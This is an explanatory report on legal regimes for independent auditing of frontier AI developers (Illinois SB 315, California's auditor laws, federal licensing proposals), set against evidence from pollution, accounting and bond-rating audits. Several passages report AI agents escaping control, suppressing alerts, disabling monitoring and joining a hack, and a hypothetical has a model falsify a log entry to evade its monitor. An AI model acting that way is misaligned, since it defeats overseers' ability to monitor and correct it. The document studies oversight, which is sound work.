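The auditor could still confirm that the first developer's quizzes took place, that the executive had the authority to act on them and that the company's public statements matched its records. It couldn't conclude that the models were safe or that the threshold made sense, because it hadn't examined either question.

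An auditor who thought the quiz was worthless would have limited scope to say so, because the act calls for recommendations on complying with Section 10, and a company can comply while using a poor test. However, the framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If those standards came to require serious testing, the auditor could question the framework of a developer that claimed to follow them but relied on a quiz.

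The act makes a company's voluntary promises binding. A developer that commits to outside testing for every model must then do it or risk a penalty. But this also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Anthropic, for example, commits to external evaluation "as appropriate", and an auditor would find it hard to show that it had broken that commitment.

Publicity may discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A large developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so customers and journalists can see what it removed. But the act doesn't prevent the change or let the auditor reject it.

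### Who can enforce the audit duty

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's main penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These violations include failing to get the audit, publishing a noncompliant document, making a banned statement and failing to follow the framework. The emergency management agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for violations involving the disclosure statement that large developers must file each year from 2027.

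The act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. An auditor that couldn't get the records it needed would have to rely on the Attorney General, who could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't satisfy the act. The auditor therefore has enforceable standing in the sense used here, but enforcement depends on one elected official's willingness to bring a case.

The act does not let the Attorney General stop a release. A bad audit report doesn't block the next model either, since the developer can publish the report, pay any penalty and release the model.

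A developer can choose to follow a federal regime instead if Illinois designates it as equivalent. That regime must also require independent audits, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a disclosure-only regime wouldn't qualify.

### Why California and New York don't require audits

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) rely on disclosure. Under both laws, developers assess their own risks and report how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the audit duty in Illinois SB 315 has "no analog in California or New York law".

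| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The disclosure rule requires a developer to describe how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The rule gives developers some reason to involve outsiders, because reporting none looks bad, but it gives evaluators no right to access. Readers also can't tell whether an evaluator had the model for three weeks or one afternoon unless the developer volunteers that detail.

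Lawmakers in both states had considered audits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to undergo annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by the risks of particular uses, so the veto doesn't show that he opposed audits.

In 2025, drafts of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement shortly before passing the bill that September. Technology companies had argued that it would be too burdensome. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but the final law does not. California has since passed separate laws on AI auditors, which include a registration scheme.

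SB 315 is otherwise mostly modelled on the laws of the two larger states, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have together created a national compliance standard in practice, because developers operate in all of them. The audit could also have effects outside Illinois, because a developer has little reason to keep a separate safety framework for that state, and anyone can read the audit report online.

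### Who supported and opposed SB 315

The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its sponsors came from both parties and included the Republican leaders of both chambers. The bill had been dormant until Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who led it, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May. The House made no changes, so the legislature passed the country's first audit mandate just over two weeks after that filing.

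Edly-Allen said she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the audits without criticising them. Pritzker presented the law as both pro-safety and pro-business, calling Illinois a leader in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

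The main opposition came from the Trump administration. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the administration's strong objection to any state laws that regulate AI developers. The objection was not specific to audits.

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's main sponsor in the House, also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* in the Illinois General Assembly. That bill would cover large chatbot companies as well as frontier developers, and it too provides for third-party audits of large frontier developers.

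### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents escaped control. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a civil code provision on public nuisance. He didn't base the case on SB 53.

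The first claim is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents break into other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing endangers the community, as a polluting factory might. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, the kind of failure an Illinois auditor would look for. But California has no such auditor, so the state had to investigate after the harm had occurred.

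Most of the evidence in the complaint's introduction comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

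Outside evaluators' findings may have helped, but the introduction doesn't credit them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the allegation that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published roughly the same number in August after visiting OpenAI. But OpenAI has also published its own technical report, so the state may not have taken the figure from their work.

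OpenAI has cited the outside work in its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing independent reports. He complained to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Inviting evaluators can therefore help a developer in court, even when their findings are unflattering.

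The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to do so.

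If the allegation is true, a state with the power to compel answers got less from OpenAI than the Hugging Face investigators got by invitation. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about what it discloses, and IBTimes UK dates one of the state's subpoenas to October, only weeks before the suit. Still, the comparison shows that the legal power to demand information doesn't guarantee getting it quickly.

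The state is asking for more than SB 315 would allow. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000, although the state may count violations differently. The court order matters more because it could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

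### The lockout under Illinois law

SB 315 gives a right of access only to a large developer's annual auditor. If, in 2028, a large developer locked out an evaluator that was testing its model under a separate agreement, the evaluator couldn't use that right to get back in.

The false log entry might be a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. That exclusion would apply if the evaluator had designed a test to see whether the model would switch off its monitor, but probably not if the evaluator had only given the model a long programming task.

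The developer would then have 72 hours to report the incident, starting when it had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The evaluator warned it on the afternoon of the tenth day, eight days before the release, so the state should have a report about five days before the launch. If California also treated the episode as an incident, its 15-day limit would allow the report to arrive a week after customers began using the model.

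If the developer decides that the risk isn't high enough to report, the evaluator can presumably use the channel that Illinois must set up for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The EU doesn't offer such a channel. Illinois must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The evaluator would take a legal risk by reporting. The act bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage safety risks, and it bans contracts that stop them from going to the authorities. These protections don't cover outside evaluators, so the developer might sue the evaluator for breaching a confidentiality agreement. A safety employee at the developer who knew about the log entry could report it with less legal risk.

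At launch, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If an outside evaluator tested the model for ten days and found concerns, the developer could truthfully report the ten days of testing. Adding that the evaluator found no concerns would be a materially false statement, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

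Whether the developer broke the act depends mostly on its framework. Launching the model early was a violation if the framework commits the developer to completing outside testing before every release. If the framework requires outside testing only "as appropriate", the developer can argue that ten days were appropriate.

The annual auditor might find the lockout in the company's records and report it as a deviation. But if the last audit report had arrived a month before the release, the next would be due about 11 months after the release. The developer would then have another 30 days to publish it, so the public might not learn of the lockout until a year after the release.

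## What changes if the government licenses the evaluators?

Illinois will let a developer hire any auditor with relevant experience, without state approval. Under a licensing scheme, a public body decides who may do the audits. It sets requirements for expertise and independence, lists the organisations that meet them, and can remove an organisation from the list. Legislators call the listed organisations independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

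Evaluators like METR currently depend on developers for access to models and for future invitations. A licence would give them an official position that no developer could take away. The value of that position would depend on whether the law requires developers to be assessed by a licensed evaluator. If it does, a developer that falls out with one evaluator has to find another on the list, but otherwise it can go without an assessment.

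### California regulates the auditors first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the IVO designation, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an organisation needs to show to become an IVO, including its qualifications, its methods and how it handles conflicts of interest. An IVO must have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and that company must not control its conclusions. The EU code defines independence in much the same way but also rules out financial dependence, while California lets an IVO take payment from the company at reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

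The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider misstatements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds could help an evaluator resist a client who wants a finding softened, because the evaluator can answer that it might lose its designation over a misleading report.

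But SB 813 gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models, records or staff. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only about its own methods, governance and funding. Nobody has to tell the state what an IVO found at a particular company. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

It is also unclear whether a group that only tests models could qualify. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. But under another clause, an IVO doesn't have to audit legal compliance to register. The agency will probably have to settle this in its criteria.

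AB 1405 covers more organisations and examines them less closely. From 1 January 2029, the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone who hasn't registered from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would presumably count, but measuring whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent presumably wouldn't.

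To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information such as its certifications and a standard operating procedure. It doesn't have to pass a test of competence. It must then follow rules on independence:

- It cannot audit a company if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It cannot audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or run.
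- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Its staff cannot seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version of the rule would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final rule lets an auditor apply for a job there within days of signing a favourable report.

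California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor's report to describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Apollo Research had to negotiate for the right to say such things about OpenAI. However, the auditor delivers the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it or send it to the state.

Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, and this duty may prove more useful to them. Developers often let outsiders read sensitive material only on company computers, so an auditor could cite the duty when asking for copies, or at least for a promise that the company will preserve the material.

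Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accounting firms, however, answer mainly to the California Board of Accountancy. Neither law prohibits a developer from locking out a registered auditor.

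California legislators dropped audit mandates from several bills besides SB 53, including a 2025 law on companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no standards and no consequences for bad auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to a mandate was the lack of rules on who may audit and how, which is why California started with the auditors. Once those rules exist, the business groups' objection will be harder to sustain.

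### What an audit is worth in court

A developer might hire an IVO voluntarily if that helped it defend lawsuits. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's 2025 draft would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

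Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and ruins its scanners, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Under the 2025 draft, the developer could have pointed to its certificate, leaving the hospital to find evidence of carelessness, most of which would be inside the company.

Under the final law, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The hospital must still prove its case in the ordinary way. The developer can cite the audit, and the court decides how much it matters.

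A law firm writing on Mondaq reads the clause as a sign that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt the developer. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that let the agent escape and the developer hadn't fixed it, the hospital would want the report as evidence that the developer knew. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against a voluntary audit.

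When legislators dropped the presumption, they also took leverage away from evaluators. The certifying bodies in the 2025 draft could have decertified a model that fell short of their requirements, and its developer would then have lost the presumption for later injuries. That threat might have made developers listen. But the presumption would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a badly tested model would have borne the consequences of the certifier's mistakes. Under the final law, a weak audit does less damage, but a developer also loses less by refusing a strict one.

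The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one for the best systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to write standards for every industry. The final law has no commission, but it requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and approved the final amendments 37 to 0.

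### Newsom's order and the expert panel

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to do the key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The original deadlines were the start of 2028 and the start of 2029, respectively. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

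The order also asked whether California should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four ideas for experts to consider:

- requiring frontier developers to have an IVO on site for regular audits
- having IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which IVOs would keep testing
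- making developers report loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack

Newsom had vetoed a bill with some similar measures two years earlier. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm and reports that he had raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

He released the recommendations on 18 November. Four people advised on the report: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and legal design.

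*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a proposal for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The testing would cover the months when a developer uses a model only internally, which the EU code's outside testing does not. California could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

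CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would consider assigning auditors to companies and would charge a levy on auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors. That could help evaluators under contract with a developer, because neither California nor Illinois law clearly protects them now.

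Neither news account says whether the panel backed stationing IVOs inside companies, the first item in Newsom's order. Testing at every stage would be difficult without regular access to a developer's systems, but an evaluator could do some of it remotely.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide which to sign. Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The part of his statement that CalMatters quotes doesn't mention evaluators. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation.

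Other states have not gone as far. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot, approved in May 2026, under which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. A Virginia law lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

### The two federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to use licensed evaluators, a duty California left out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government institute that already tests models by agreement with developers, would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences.

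Large developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Illinois auditors have no mandate to judge adequacy, so a framework that rested on one short biology quiz could pass in Illinois but fail a federal assessment.

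The IVO would also have timely access to unredacted materials, records and personnel. Access to personnel is an important addition, because the Illinois access clause mentions only materials. CAISI would receive the results and could refer a case to the US Attorney General or another federal agency. The public would get much less, because CAISI's periodic public reports would summarise findings in aggregate. Readers might learn that two of seven developers had weak safeguards without learning which two.

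The same month, Anthropic published a more open proposal, a framework for legislation that would have an independent evaluator review each covered developer's risk report and publish its conclusions. The evaluator could say whether it agreed with the developer and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

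| | California's two laws | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an outside evaluator? | No | Yes, twice a year | Yes, regularly |
| What can the evaluator see? | Whatever the developer agrees to | Unredacted materials, records and staff | Unredacted risk reports, the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions |
| Who must receive the findings? | The developer | CAISI, with aggregate summaries for the public | The public |
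| What can follow from a bad finding? | Nothing required by law | Referral for enforcement | Blocking or reversing a release, which Dario Amodei supports in an accompanying essay |

The second federal proposal is the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The IVOs would verify that developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. On that description, an IVO would have to judge whether a safeguard works, not just check that the company had written one down.

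Neither proposal had become law by the time Newsom released his panel's report in mid-November. Obernolte supports the FRONTIER AI Act, and fellow Californian Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in Congress, has promised to propose AI safety legislation there.

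### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration already wants to remove state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). In *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), the California governor's office called the order a threat to laws that protect the public.

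An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. It would find little to attack in SB 813, which requires nothing of developers. The audit mandate in Illinois is an easier target, and so would be any mandate California based on the panel's report.

Congress could override state audit laws with a federal statute (preemption), leave them in place, or let a federal audit satisfy them. Illinois has prepared for the third option by allowing developers to follow an equivalent federal regime.

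If Congress passed the Great American draft's audit rules and preempted the Illinois audit, evaluators would gain access to staff and a mandate to judge whether safeguards were adequate. But the public would get only aggregate reports, whereas Illinois requires each large developer to publish a summary of its audit's findings. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether a particular company had kept its promises, even though the audits had improved.

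Preemption would also leave evaluators with a single licensor. If California and the federal government each ran a licensing scheme, an evaluator that lost favour with one could keep working under the other.

### Whose favour does a licensed evaluator need?

Evaluators say they hold back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

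Licensing could ease this pressure if developers had to hire licensed evaluators. An evaluator that lost one client would still hold its licence, and other developers would still need a licensed evaluator. It would also have a reason to be strict, since the government could revoke its licence for a misleading report.

A licence protects a strict evaluator only to the extent that the licensor demands the same of its competitors, because a developer that can choose any licensed evaluator can still avoid the strictest one. If Congress required licensed assessments and CAISI licensed five IVOs, one might insist on reading the raw logs of every serious incident while the other four accepted summaries. The developer could then hire one of the four, and the strict IVO would keep its licence but lose the work. CAISI could fix this by requiring IVOs to read the raw logs and revoking the licences of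 those that didn't.

The bond-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. The US securities regulator had already officially recognized the largest agencies, but that didn't make them independent of the sellers who paid them. This recognition may have made matters worse, because investors treated the ratings as more reliable than they were.

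Another worry is that evaluators would come to depend on the government instead. Under both federal proposals, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, would control licences, and it answers to a president who has called the campaign to slow AI down a "conspiracy". An IVO that wanted to report that a leading American model was too dangerous to release might worry about its licence. Nobody has evidence that CAISI would punish such a report, and an official who tried would have to give a reason. But a reason is easy to find when the grounds for revoking a licence are vague. California's test of whether conduct casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's objectivity could apply to an evaluator that had publicly criticised the companies it assessed, as well as to a corrupt one.

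Kalkar and colleagues worry about both industry and ideological capture. They suggest the licensing body could be separate from any government agency. They would also have lawmakers decide which risks need independent evaluation, so that IVOs would apply the criteria but not choose them. This would make it harder to accuse an evaluator of pursuing its own agenda, but it would also leave the evaluator less room to investigate dangers the lawmakers hadn't thought of.

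A government would find it difficult to use a licence as a threat against an evaluator if the licence had a fixed term, the reasons for any revocation were published and the evaluator could appeal. Under AB 1405, registered auditors get written notice and a chance to contest their removal. SB 813 leaves the procedure for IVOs to the agency, so the criteria due in May 2027 will show how secure the designation is.

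For most purposes, it seems better for evaluators to answer to a government licensor than to a developer, because the licensor doesn't earn money from the model's release and courts can review its decisions. The exception is when the government itself wants the model released quickly.

### The lockout under the FRONTIER AI Act

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER AI Act, and the developer in the earlier hypothetical then locks out its evaluator over the false log entry, on the tenth of twenty days and a week before the release.

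If the evaluator was testing under a private agreement, the six-monthly duty probably wouldn't help it. The duty requires the developer to undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO, and the private testing wasn't one. If the last assessment ended two months before the release, the next wouldn't be due until customers had been using the model for four months, and the IVO might not know to look for the log entry.

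The evaluator would have more leverage if it were the licensed IVO and the twenty days were the required assessment. The developer would need a completed assessment before the deadline and couldn't get one from an IVO it had locked out. With the deadline a week away, the developer would have to let the evaluator back in or break the law. But with three months left, it could release the model on schedule, hire a different IVO and still comply, because the six-month interval runs from the last assessment regardless of when the model is released.

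The IVO's right to return would depend on the terms of access. If Congress adopted the terms in the Great American draft, the IVO could demand the monitoring records and interview the engineers who had seen the false entry. It would also send its results to CAISI, so the developer couldn't keep the episode from the government. CAISI could refer the lockout to the Attorney General.

This would show the finding to someone with power over the developer, probably before the release, but it wouldn't necessarily delay the release. The Assembly committee's summary lists referring cases and disciplining IVOs among CAISI's powers, but not stopping a developer from selling a model. The Attorney General could go to court, though a week is a short time to prepare a case about an ambiguous test result.

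The developer might respond by complaining to the licensor that the IVO had mishandled confidential data or mistaken an artificial test for real behaviour. The IVO would then have to defend its licence while trying to regain access. But it would take a greater risk by agreeing to leave the log entry out of its report, because CAISI could revoke its licence when the omission came to light.

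## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

The Illinois law and the EU code both let a developer pick its own outside evaluator, and licensing alone wouldn't change that. Companies in other industries have hired their own auditors for decades, and researchers have measured how this affects what the auditors report. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed the arrangement at randomly chosen plants and left it unchanged at the rest.

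### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

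The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review.

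Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different in 2009 and 2010. Their study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
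- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges sent staff, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

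Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in chimney gases, with 73% of all plants in a narrow band just below it. The back-checkers found 59% of plants over the limit. The auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they stood out.

The pattern held for other pollutants. At plants that hired their own auditors, about 56% of back-check readings met the legal limit, but the auditors reported that about 84% did. The reform cut this gap from about 29 percentage points to about five, a fall of 81%.

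Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The reform therefore didn't work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

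The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly when it had reason to fear the regulator's response.

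The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or last beyond two years, since back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

The researchers also introduced the reform as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers didn't randomize it separately.

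Independent assignment of evaluators and back-checks of their reports probably need to be combined, as a hypothetical AI example shows. Suppose an evaluator can win next year's $300,000 contract by softening its report. An overseer back-checks one report in five, and an evaluator it catches loses $1 million in future work. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the evaluator still gains by softening the report. If someone other than the developer assigns evaluators, the developer has no contract to offer, and softening the report brings only the risk of the penalty. But without back-checks, an assigned evaluator could collect its fee and skip the testing.

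### Accounting, where a regulator checks the auditors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2002 Congress left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The board inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and publishes a report each time. Gujarat's back-checks also tested auditors' work, but there the auditors were assigned and paid from pooled fees.

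The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure because every auditor of a US-listed company is subject to them. However, some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared inspectable and uninspectable auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. He found no difference between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspections caused the improvement.

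One of his measures, warnings about a client's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, which uses the PCAOB's inspection data, found that audits containing such a warning were more likely to be deficient. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves rather than because they examined the client more carefully.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, also conclude that inspections improve audits of companies' internal controls by getting auditors to fix faulty procedures. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that after their first inspection, foreign auditors also did better work for clients that weren't listed in the US. Similarly, in Gujarat, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check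 became more accurate at plants under the old system.

But the client can still fire its auditor. A later version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that fixing faults tends to raise an auditor's fees and lead to more unfavourable opinions, both of which make dismissal more likely. The paper also notes that the PCAOB doesn't choose audits for inspection at random, so the faults its inspectors find may not be typical.

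The body that checks auditors can also come under pressure. Under the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5%.

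The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Audits may really have improved, as they had in the two previous years. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so the public can't compare the published reports with the inspectors' drafts.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Bond-rating agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses those four years to compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

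The increase was limited to bonds that offered S&P a greater temptation, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. This makes a general shift in S&P's standards a less likely explanation.

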